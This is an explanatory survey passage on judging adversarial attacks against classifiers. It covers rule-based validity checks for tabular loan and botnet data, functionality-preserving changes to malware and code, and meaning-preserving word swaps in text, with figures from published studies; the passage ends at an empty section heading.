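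A single validity question can also combine two conditions. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two people judged whether each generated image was a valid example of its original class. For a handwritten digit, a "no" could mean that the image showed a different digit or no digit at all. The share of digits that passed rose from 44% to 80% when the generator stayed closer to typical images, but the answers don't separate the two kinds of failure.

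### When the validity check is wrong

People can look at a few thousand pictures, but larger tests need an automatic check, which can make two kinds of mistake. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on tabular data, defines two properties of a good check, one for each kind of mistake. Let X be the set of inputs that are genuinely possible, and T the set of rules that the check applies.

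- T is **sound** if every input that satisfies T is in X, so nothing impossible gets through.
- T is **complete** if every input in X satisfies T, so nothing possible gets rejected.

A check can easily be made sound alone by rejecting everything, or complete alone by accepting everything. Since nobody can list all of X, Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate both properties. For completeness, they measure the share of real records that pass, using records that were not used to derive the rules. For soundness, they take a few hand-written rules known to be right, such as that a client whom a bank has never contacted can't have a result from an earlier campaign. They change a real record to break one of these rules and measure how often the check rejects the altered record.

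Both errors feed straight into the attack success rate. Suppose the attack changes the decision and gives a valid candidate on a share v of the inputs, and changes the decision with an invalid candidate on a share u. A check with completeness c and soundness s then gives a measured rate of

c·v + (1 − s)·u.

Suppose the true rate, v, is 20% and u is 40%. The table applies the formula to three sets of rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues extracted automatically from a bank's marketing records.

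| Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness | Measured rate when the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 57.0% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 27.6% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 2.9% |

An unsound check makes the classifier look weaker than it is, and an incomplete one makes it look safer. The errors can also cancel. With c at 0.5 and s at 0.75 the measured rate is exactly 20%, but half of the counted successes are invalid and half of the real ones are missing. (The calculation assumes that the check does as well on attack outputs as on the test records. It may do worse, because an attack that searches within the rules can end up in their gaps. And the 100% only means that the rules caught every violation of the four hand-written ones.)

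Riccio and Tonella found both errors in one batch of images. Two automatic validators in their study learn what normal data look like and reject anything unusual. A generator called DeepXplore had made handwritten digits with altered lighting, and the two human judges agreed on 93 of them, judging 75 valid and 18 invalid. One validator rejected 65 of the 75 valid images, apparently because the backgrounds were no longer pure black, and accepted all 18 invalid ones. A tester relying on it would have counted 28 valid failures, but the judges considered only 10 of those images valid. Overall, automatic and human judgement agreed 78% of the time in this study, a figure that gives little indication of how poorly a validator can perform on one batch.

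Incompleteness is easy to look for, because a tester can run the check on the clean inputs. If it rejects unaltered records from real customers, it will reject some good candidates too. Unsoundness is harder to look for, because a tester has to know what an impossible input looks like or try to build the real input. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried building real inputs from 11 live phishing pages, editing each page by hand to match the attack's output. At best, they could make the edits and fool the detector for about 55% of the pages. Adding the automatically extracted rules didn't help, because those rules had missed subtle relations between different kinds of links on a page.

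A low success rate under strict rules may also mean that the attack was poor. Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the examples that standard attacks produced broke the rules of their domain. When they enforced the rules, the classifier's accuracy recovered by as much as 34%, and they concluded that domains with such rules are naturally more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues applied the same kind of rules to phishing data, using an attack designed for tabular data. It satisfied the rules and fooled the model on 87.6% of inputs, compared with at most 60.0% in the earlier work. So at least part of the apparent robustness came from attacks that handled the rules badly.

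### Who the budget is supposed to describe

Gilmer and colleagues think that small-norm tests represent real attackers poorly. They looked for an actual product or service whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found none. Attackers often benefit from being discreet, but their changes usually don't have to be unnoticeable. The literature's favourite example is a stop sign with subtle markings that confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, and many defences against small perturbations make this easier because they raise the ordinary error rate. Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers who claim a security benefit should start from a realistic attacker,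 and that others should give a different reason for studying small changes.

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. They call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" and agree that robustness within a budget doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they defend the setting as precise. Anyone who finds enough counterexamples can refute a claim such as "80% accuracy against any L-infinity change of 8/255", whereas a claim to resist realistic attackers often can't be refuted. They also give reasons for testing that don't depend on an attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, and a deliberate search may be far more likely to find it. Jacobsen and colleagues also call norm robustness a useful benchmark task, despite their criticism.

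Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. In the earlier one, he notes that work on small perturbations can be valuable as basic research, and argues that the choice of a defence should depend on how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a defended image classifier beat an undefended one only if attackers using a particular small-norm method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Researchers still disagree about how much a failure within the budget shows. Carlini and colleagues say that a model that isn't robust to small-norm changes is "almost certainly" not robust to more realistic threats either. That is convincing when the attacker can set every number in the input, as with an uploaded image file, because an attacker who can make larger changes than the budget allows can also make the smaller ones.

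The argument is much weaker when the budget includes inputs that can't exist. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) tested neural networks on Lending Club loans and on botnet traffic. Ordinary PGD produced no successful candidates that satisfied the domain's rules on either dataset. A version of PGD that included the rules in its objective succeeded on 9.85% of the loans and none of the traffic. The loan model was vulnerable, but the candidates from ordinary PGD were not evidence of this.

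## Writing validity rules for business records

Loan applications, payments and network logs are rows in a table, and each column has a meaning. An attack that treats the columns as independent numbers, as PGD does with pixels, usually produces a row that no real process could have created. Testers therefore write down the conditions that real rows meet and check every row the attack produces against them.

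### Three kinds of rule

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that propose attacks on tabular data, and they sort the rules into three kinds:

- Mutability rules list the fields that the attacker can't change, such as a date of birth.
- Structural rules set each field's type and range. An age has to be a whole number between 0 and 120, say, and a field with categories has to hold exactly one of them. Models usually store a category as several yes-or-no columns, one for each option, so an attack that changes those columns separately can make an applicant 0.6 a tenant and 0.4 a homeowner.
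- Relations connect fields to each other. Total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

Structural rules are the easiest to apply, since rounding and clipping are often enough. Of the 53 studies, 38 apply structural rules, 33 apply mutability rules and 28 apply relation rules. Only 13 apply all three kinds, so the success rates in the other 40 may include rows that could not exist or that the attacker could not produce.

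Far fewer studies check whether the true label stays the same after the change; Dyrmishi and colleagues count six. Some researchers omit this check on purpose. Kireev and colleagues, whose work is in the review, argue that an attacker who gets the desired decision with a record that could exist is a threat even if the correct label has changed.

### A rule set for a loan application

Suppose a lender's model gives each application a risk score and rejects it if the score is above 0.200. The application below scores 0.220, and the applicant really is a bad risk. The norm budget is an L-infinity limit of 0.05, with each field rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

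| Field | Clean value | Validity rule | Change the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 9 years | Fixed (credit bureau) | – |
| Existing debt payments, M | $800 a month | Fixed (credit bureau) | – |
| Interest rate, R | 1% a month | Fixed (the lender sets it) | – |
| Term, T | 36 months | 36 or 60 | None |
| Loan amount, L | $10,000 | Whole dollars, 1,000 to 40,000 | $1,950 |
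| Instalment, I | $332.14 | L·R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1), to the cent | $75 |
| Annual income, Y | $48,000 | Whole dollars, 1 to 200,000 | $10,000 |
| Debt ratio, D | 0.200 | 12M / Y, to three decimals | 0.05 |
| Home | Rent | Exactly one of rent, mortgage, own | None |

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* uses the same instalment formula for Lending Club loans. The model is invented. Its score falls by 0.01 for every $20 off the instalment and for every 0.01 off the debt ratio, and it ignores the other fields. Here are three candidates.

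| Candidate | Within budget | Valid | Score | Decision | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment cut to $262.14, nothing else changed | yes | no | 0.185 | accepted | 1.69 |
| Income $50,000, debt ratio 0.192 | yes | yes | 0.212 | rejected | 1.55 |
| Income $54,000, debt ratio 0.178 | yes | yes | 0.198 | accepted | 1.62 |

Only the application with an income of $54,000 is a successful attack. The one with the low instalment has the highest loss and gets accepted, but the instalment on a $10,000 loan with these terms is $332.14 a month, so no such application can exist.

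A record can pass the validity rules even if its true label has changed. If the applicant lied about the income, the right decision is still to reject, but if the applicant got a raise, accepting may be correct. The row of numbers is the same in both cases, so the tester has to state which case they are assuming.

The rules for the instalment and the debt ratio also need a tolerance. The exact ratio for an income of $54,000 is 0.1777…, and a rule requiring exact equality would reject the lender's own rounded records. However, an attacker can exploit a loose tolerance. If the instalment may be off by $5, the attacker can lower the score by 0.0025 without changing anything else.

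In practice, the applicant enters an income and the lender's software calculates the ratio. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) points out that an applicant may not know which columns the lender computes internally. In its set-up, a monitoring system also checks each row and quarantines any that breaks a rule. An attack that edits the instalment column directly is therefore a poor model of a dishonest applicant. It is closer to someone who can write to the lender's database, and even that person's edit would fail the check.

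### Where the rules come from

Most rules come from people who know the data. For the Lending Club loans, *A Unified Framework* defines ten relations between fields and holds 19 fields fixed because the lender controls them. For a set of botnet traffic (connections made by hijacked computers), it defines 360 relations. Some come from network standards, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes, and others from what the attacker can do, since a botnet operator can add connections but can't remove them. Of the 19 studies in the 2025 review that enforce relations explicitly, 14 use relations written by hand and five use relations extracted from data.

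Regulations and company policy also supply rules, such as a cap on the loan as a share of income. But a cap may limit only what the lender approves, not what an applicant can submit. In that case, a test that discards applications above the cap as invalid leaves out cases the system will face.

Databases offer another source. A denial constraint is a list of conditions that can never all hold for the same pair of records. For the loan data, one such constraint is

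not (L = L′ and R = R′ and T = T′ and I ≠ I′),

which means that two loans with the same amount, rate and term can't have different instalments. A computer can find this pattern in stored loans without knowing the formula. It only catches a false instalment if the database holds a loan of exactly the same amount, though. A version with inequalities covers more cases:

not (L > L′ and R = R′ and T = T′ and I < I′).

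A larger loan can't have a smaller instalment on the same terms. If the database holds a $9,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months, with an instalment of $298.93, the $10,000 candidate on the same terms breaks the constraint because its instalment is only $262.14.

Ben-Tov and colleagues mine such constraints automatically for their attack system, CaFA. They accept a constraint even if a small share of the records break it. Older methods, including the one Sheatsley and colleagues used, keep only constraints that every record satisfies, so one typing error in the data can remove a true constraint.

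Missing rules make an attack look more successful than it is, and excessive rules make it look less successful. Without the instalment formula, the $262.14 candidate would count as a success. Excessive rules are easy to write by accident. For the Lending Club data, the allowed range of each field is the range seen in the training set, so a genuine applicant who earns more than anyone in that set breaks a rule, and the test can't find an attack that uses such an income. Five studies in the review let the attack alter only fields known to have little functional impact, which keeps the rows realistic but narrows the search and may make the attack weaker.

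### Four ways to enforce them

One way to enforce the rules is to run an ordinary attack and then throw away every candidate that breaks one. In *A Unified Framework*, plain PGD fooled one neural network on 22.2% of the loan applications and another on all of the botnet traffic, but the rules eliminated all of those candidates. The resulting success rate of 0% is correct for PGD but greatly understates how vulnerable the networks are. With the same budgets, a search that took the rules into account succeeded on 97.48% of the loans and 100% of the botnet traffic.

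After an attack produces an invalid candidate, a program can repair it until it satisfies the rules, for example by rounding a whole-number field or recomputing a total. Because this changes the candidate, the tester has to run all the checks again. In the application with the $262.14 instalment, recomputing the instalment from the loan amount puts it back to $332.14, and the model rejects the application as before. Keeping the instalment and lowering the loan to match would require a $2,108 cut, which is outside the attack's budget.

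Thirteen studies in the review enforce relations without stating them as rules. Most commonly they use a generative model, a network that learns what real rows look like and produces similar ones. Such a model only weakly guarantees validity. The review cites a test by Stoian and colleagues in which up to 99% of the generated rows broke the rules.

**Adding a penalty during the search** means turning each rule into a number that is zero when the candidate satisfies the rule and grows as the candidate gets further from satisfying it. *A Unified Framework* gives a conversion for each type of rule.

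| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with a tiny τ |
| a = b | abs(a − b) |
| a is one of c₁, …, c_k | the smallest abs(a − cᵢ) |
| rule A and rule B | penalty A + penalty B |
| rule A or rule B | the smaller of the two penalties |

For the loan application, this gives

- instalment: abs(I − L·R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1))
- debt ratio: abs(D − 12M / Y)
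- term: min(abs(T − 36), abs(T − 60))
- home: abs(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1), plus min(abs(hᵢ), abs(hᵢ − 1)) for each of the three columns.

The home field needs both parts of the rule. If an applicant is recorded as 0.6 tenant and 0.4 homeowner, the columns add up to 1, so only the second part gives a penalty, which is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

Conditional rules can be converted to penalties in the same way. In a dataset of phishing addresses, an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. If a is the number of times "http" appears and b is the number of slashes, the rule is "a ≤ 0 or b > 0", and its penalty is min(max(0, a), max(0, τ − b)).

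The attack then maximises

L(x′, y) − Σ penalty(x′, ωᵢ),

where L is the loss and the sum runs over the rules ωᵢ. This is how C-PGD works, the version of PGD that succeeded on 9.85% of the loans.

An application with a low penalty can still be invalid, just as one with a high loss can still be classified correctly. The $262.14 instalment is $70 away from the correct value, and dividing by the field's range of $1,500 gives a penalty of 0.047. With a loss of 1.69, that application has an objective of 1.69 − 0.05 = 1.64. The application with an income of $54,000 has a loss of 1.62 and no penalty, so its objective is 1.62. A search that keeps the candidate with the highest objective will return the impossible application and discard the successful attack.

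Multiplying the penalties by a larger number would reverse the order in this case, but the objective would still mix two quantities that a test has to keep separate. The candidate is valid only if the penalty is zero or within the stated tolerance, and the test should check this separately at the end. The attack should also make this check at every step, for the same reason it should check the decision then, and keep any candidate that passes.

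Penalties can also interfere with each other. *A Unified Framework* attributes C-PGD's failure on the botnet data to the 360 relations, whose gradients can point in different or opposite directions.

**Projecting with a solver.** A constraint solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions exactly. After an ordinary attack, it can look for the valid row closest to the invalid candidate. For the application with the $262.14 instalment, the closest valid row (by straight-line distance in the rescaled fields) is a loan of about $9,100 with an instalment of $302.25. This row is valid and within the budget, but its score is 0.205 and the model rejects it.

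In the experiments, *A Unified Framework* passed PGD's candidates to a solver. All of the botnet candidates became valid, but none of them fooled the network any more. On the loan data, the solver found a valid row within the budget for only 2.43% of the inputs, and none of those rows fooled the network.

In the invented example, a successful attack was still available: a loan of $8,050 with an instalment of $267.38 is valid, just inside the budget, and accepted with a score of 0.188. The solver missed it because it searched only for the nearest valid row. To address this, Ben-Tov and colleagues' system, CaFA, first runs TabPGD, a form of PGD that respects types and ranges and changes few fields, so its candidates have fewer broken relations to repair. The solver then uses heuristics meant to preserve the misclassification while it repairs the row. They report more valid successes than earlier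 attacks, with smaller changes to fewer fields. The mining step has limits, and Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, left CaFA out of their tests because it couldn't handle the number of constraints in their datasets.

Researchers also combine these methods. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate PGD steps with steps of a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. Each denoising step also moves the row to reduce its violation of the rules. The method works for complicated equations, but they show that it can get stuck when it starts too far from real data.

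### Searching within the rules

MOEVA, the search that succeeded on 97.48% of the loans, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the clean record, which already satisfies every rule. In each round it mixes and randomly alters the copies, then keeps the best ones, judged separately on the model's score, the distance from the clean record and the total penalty. It needs only the model's scores, so it can also attack random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient. A final candidate passes only if its score is on the other side of the threshold, its distance is within the budget and its penalty is zero.

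*A Unified Framework* reports how often each attack met the rules and the budget, how often it fooled the model, and how often the same candidate did both.

| Target and attack | Met the rules and budget | Fooled the model | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network, C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Loans, neural network, MOEVA | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Loans, random forest, MOEVA | 99.98% | 61.84% | 41.51% |

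MOEVA found a valid candidate for nearly every loan and a candidate that fooled the random forest for 62% of loans, but it found one candidate that met both conditions for only 42%. A tester who checked validity and misclassification on different candidates, or published only the first two rates, would greatly overstate the attack's success.

Because MOEVA is slow, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) rebuilt the gradient attack as CAPGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*. Like Auto-PGD, CAPGD halves its step size when progress stalls. It also carries over part of the previous step, and starts once from the clean record and once from a random point. After every step, it recomputes each field that a formula determines, such as the instalment. Their combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. CAA checks the rules, the label and the budget before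 it counts a success, and it counts an invalid candidate as a correct classification.

They tested five neural-network designs for tabular data with an L2 budget of 0.5. On the Lending Club data, they attacked only loans that the model correctly rejected. The table gives each network's accuracy on all the loans it should reject, including those it wrongly accepted before any attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

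| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

C-PGD left every accuracy at its "no attack" value. The comparison is a little harsh, since C-PGD ran for only 10 steps here and 1,000 in its original test, but CAPGD also ran for 10 steps and removed nearly all of the accuracy of three networks. Recomputing the formula fields made a large difference on this dataset. TabNet kept 30.4% accuracy without it and 6.3% with it. On the other three datasets, recomputing made almost no difference.

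The botnet results show that a model can easily look robust when the attack's search is too weak. CAPGD didn't lower the accuracy of any of the five networks, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's from 96.1% to 0.0%. RLN still had 94.0% accuracy after MOEVA's standard 100 rounds, so Simonetto and colleagues might have called it robust, but its accuracy fell to zero with 1,000 rounds. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even with 1,000 rounds.

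On the loan data, raising the budget from 1 to 5 increased STG's accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 48.9%, which is another warning sign. Every candidate allowed by the smaller budget is also allowed by the larger one, so the higher accuracy means the search did worse in the larger space, not that the network became safer.

TabularBench uses the CAA attack to compare more than 200 models on five datasets covering loans, botnet traffic, phishing addresses, malware and the survival of intensive-care patients. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between accuracy under attacks that ignore the validity rules and accuracy under attacks that obey them. A developer who chose the most robust model using plain PGD, which ignores the rules, could easily choose one that is weak against attacks that obey them.

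Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked records, helped some networks enormously. On the loans, TabTransformer's accuracy under CAA rose from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%. VIME only reached 10.4%, and TabNet stopped rejecting any of the loans it should reject, even without an attack. (These scores cover only the loans that deserve rejection, so a model that rejected everybody would get 100%.)

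Almost all of this work, including the 2025 review, comes from one group at the University of Luxembourg, which also built the strongest attack in its own benchmark. The rules, datasets and attacks are public, so others can check them, but an independent attack might well lower some of the figures further.

### Foundation models and kernel machines

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. To classify a loan, it takes some labelled loans as input along with the new one, with no further training. Djilani and colleagues ran CAA against two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the same L2 budget of 0.5. On the Lending Club data, TabPFNv2 kept 8.5% accuracy and TabICL 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for STG, the best specialised model. On this dataset, the newer models are about as fragile as TabTransformer. They could only be given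 10,000 example loans, because they don't accept or can't handle more.

To defend these models, they also replaced some of the example loans with attacked versions, without changing the network. This raised accuracy under attack on the loans from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, compared with 81.5% for adversarially trained STG in the same study. Adversarially trained STG had scored only 12.1% in TabularBench, so the benefit of adversarial training seems to depend heavily on how it is done.

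Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used CaFA to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to the training examples. The tabular tests covered income, phishing and bank-marketing data, though most of the study is about images. Across all tests, kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly than ordinary neural networks as the budget grew, with a gap of up to 70 percentage points on some two-class tasks. On certain datasets, kernel machines did nearly as well as adversarially trained networks.

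### Does training on impossible records help?

Attacks that ignore the rules take little compute, so training on them would be useful if it also protected a model against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether it does for botnet traffic, text and malware. In each case they trained one model on unrealistic attacks and another on a realistic attack, then measured both models' accuracy under the realistic attack.

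| Task | No defence | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris botnet) | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For botnets, the unrealistic attack was PGD. None of its candidates satisfied the rules, yet training on them protected the network completely. For text, the unrealistic attack put typing errors into words, and training on it gave only part of the protection that training on synonym swaps gave. For malware, training on PGD made almost no difference.

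Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the directions in which the attacks move the input, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The realistic and unrealistic attacks had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 on botnets, around 0.9 on text, and only 0.39 on malware. On botnets, both attacks made their biggest change to the same field, the number of bytes sent from port 443, even though PGD's changes broke the validity rules.

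The network with the perfect botnet score may still be vulnerable to MOEVA, the genetic search. The score was measured against FENCE, a realistic attack that follows gradients, and on similar botnet data MOEVA broke networks that CAPGD, another gradient attack, could not.

The malware test also included MOEVA with rules for how the columns of a program file relate to each other. All of its candidates satisfied those rules, but training on them left accuracy at 75.75%, slightly below the undefended model. Generating four times as many training examples didn't help. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters actual program files and runs each one to see whether it still works. It changed hundreds of columns describing the functions a program imports, which MOEVA had not changed. AIMED's examples were the only ones that protected the model, but each took about 45 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds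 for PGD.

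## Checking that altered programs and texts keep their function or meaning

A loan application is already a row of numbers, so an applicant could submit any row that meets the rules. A malware detector instead computes its row from a file, for instance by noting which permissions the program requests, and the attacker has to submit a file. Many files can produce the same row, and some rows match no working file. The candidates in the MOEVA malware test satisfied every rule about how the columns relate, but they were rows rather than files, so the test did not show that working programs matched them.

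### From feature values back to a working file

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, work out what this gap means for an attack. Write z for the real object, such as a file, and φ for the calculation that turns it into feature values, so that x = φ(z). An attack on the feature values looks for a perturbation δ such that the classifier mislabels x + δ. The attacker then needs a real object with those values, and usually gets one with

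φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

The extra term η stands for side effects, which are features that change only because the altered object has to keep working. For example, adding a new component to a program requires adding the other components it depends on.

Suppose a detector flags any file that scores above 0, and a file scores 0.8. Adding one feature lowers the score by 1.0, so with that change alone the file would score −0.2 and pass. But if every working file with that feature must also have a second one that adds 0.5, the working file scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, but not if δ was already the best perturbation that the limits on the features allow.

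Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no allowed set of feature values fools the classifier, no real object does either, provided the limits on the features exclude nothing that a real object could have. They also prove that if the attacker can turn every allowed set of values into a real object, then any allowed set that fools the classifier guarantees that a real object does too. Image files come close to meeting this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately. When the condition isn't met, as with programs, finding feature values that fool the classifier shows only that an attack may exist.

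### Four conditions on the real object

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four conditions in advance:

1. **Available changes.** The attacker uses only the kinds of alteration that the test allows, such as adding to an object but not removing anything.
2. **Preserved behaviour.** The altered object gives the same results as the original on every test in a stated suite.
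3. **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the altered object takes it for a genuine one.
4. **Survival of preprocessing.** If A is a step that a system might apply before classifying, such as image compression, then A(z′) = z′.

The first three conditions correspond roughly to what the attacker can do, whether the true label stays the same and whether the result looks suspicious. The fourth is new, and its formula is stricter than an attack requires. Compression could change a few pixels of a candidate and leave it misclassified, so the candidate would violate the formula but still fool the system. If the system under test includes compression, the tester can run the candidate through the whole system. The fourth condition is useful only when the tester wants to know whether an attack would survive a defence that nobody has installed yet.

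### A suite of tests stands in for behaviour

Ideally, an altered program behaves the same as the original on every possible input. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines this as returning the same value or raising the same error, having the same external effects, and stopping whenever the original stops. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so the paper instead requires the same result on each test in a project's own suite. Pierazzi and colleagues also define preserved behaviour by a test suite.

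A test suite can miss a change in a program's behaviour if it lacks the inputs that reveal it. For example, a program might compute a loan's monthly instalment with the formula used for the Lending Club loans. At an interest rate of zero that formula divides zero by zero, so the program has a separate line for this case that divides the loan by the number of months. If an altered version loses that line, a test with an interest-free loan will show the difference. But if every test uses a positive rate, the two versions will agree on all of them and the tester will record that their behaviour is the same.

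The test suite must also run the behaviour that gave the program its label. If an alteration stops a malicious program from doing harm, a detector that accepts it is correct, even if the program still opens and responds normally. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found in *DroidBreaker* that earlier studies of Android malware overstated attack success because they checked only that altered apps installed and launched, not that the apps behaved as before while running.

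A test suite can also be too strict. A program that prints the time will fail a test for identical output even when compared with an exact copy of itself. Testers can catch this by first comparing two runs of the original program, just as they can run a validity rule on clean records.

Alterations designed to preserve function or meaning need tests too. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, implemented 39 kinds of code change, taken from four publications, that were meant to preserve a program's behaviour. They applied each kind to real functions and read up to 20 results for each. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

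Hort and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other 16 changes may also be faulty. A kind of change that breaks one function in 20 would have a 36% chance of passing a check of 20 functions. With those 16 changes, two models that look for security flaws gave a different answer in 49% of cases. Both models were right on fewer than 65% of functions to begin with, so some of the new answers corrected mistakes. Using all 39 changes would also have counted correct responses to real changes in the code as model errors.

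### Does an altered program have to look normal?

Scano and colleagues keep the conditions on available changes and behaviour but argue that the other two shouldn't be strict requirements. They say that no machine-learning malware detector yet applies the preprocessing steps that clean inputs, and that these steps are harder to get right than people claim.

Scano and colleagues argue that an altered app may only have to get past the detector, and that fooling a human analyst as well is a different goal. They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who found no convincing case of an attacker who needs unnoticeable changes. Scano and colleagues also object that plausibility is largely theoretical in this field. Pierazzi and colleagues said that their method produced plausible programs, but no one had run a study asking analysts whether they agreed.

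Pierazzi and colleagues consider the condition critical wherever a person audits the object, such as source code that has to look hand-written. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) reports a 2022 argument that altered code should keep its natural meaning as well as its operational one, so that it reads the same way to a programmer as well as running the same way.

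Gilmer and colleagues' finding is weak evidence against requiring plausibility, because a plausible change doesn't have to be unnoticeable. An altered file can differ greatly from the original and still look like an ordinary file. The point about the attacker's goal is stronger, because an odd-looking file does the same damage as a normal-looking one if nobody inspects it before it runs. So a test should require plausibility when a person could notice an odd file and stop the attack, and the tester should say who that person is. The lack of human studies seems a better reason to run some than to drop the requirement.

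### Four conditions for altered text

A tester can't run a text to see whether it still works. A text has its effect on readers, so a check of its meaning has to start with how they understand it. Text also has no real equivalent of a change too small to see, because two different sentences look different.

In 2020, researchers had no common definition of a successful attack on a text classifier. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the altered text must fool the model and meet whichever of four linguistic conditions suit the setting.

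| Condition | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | heavy misspelling, such as "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect an alteration | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

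Not every attacker has to meet all four requirements. Someone who hands in a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar, but someone who shares a pirated PDF doesn't need to hide the changes, because the people who download it know about them and don't care. An edit that keeps the meaning can also change the correct label. If a classifier sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

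Morris and colleagues then examined two leading attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier gets the text wrong. The classifiers judged whether reviews were positive or negative. For each pairing of attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 successful candidates and paid ten people per candidate to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. They counted the meaning as preserved if the average was at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one example, an attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a film review, and the classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, as a human reader might.

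People tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, so earlier surveys that asked about similarity overstated how well the attacks preserved meaning.

The researchers checked grammar with LanguageTool, a program that applies thousands of hand-written rules. Of all the changes, 38% introduced grammatical errors. The rate was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack. To test whether people could spot altered text, the researchers mixed original film reviews with ones that TextFooler had altered and asked people which were which. People were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

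TextFooler allows a swap when the two words' vectors, lists of numbers that represent how the words are used, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues kept the search the same but tightened the conditions. They used further surveys to find the similarity at which people agreed that the meaning survived, and settled on 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences. They also rejected any candidate in which LanguageTool found a new error.

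| Dataset | Meaning score, original conditions | Meaning score, tightened | Attack success, original conditions | Attack success, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

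The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The grammar rule contributed little to this drop, since removing it alone raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset. Removing the word-similarity rule raised the rate to between 53% and 87%, so most of the original attack's success came from swaps that people wouldn't accept as synonyms.

The low success rates don't prove that the classifiers are robust. The thresholds were set by average ratings, so they also reject some good swaps, and the attack tried only word swaps. The TextFooler paper had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack's because its conditions were looser. Under identical conditions, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, with 12.0% against 10.6% on the short film reviews, though it needed far more queries.

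### Do readers still give the same label?

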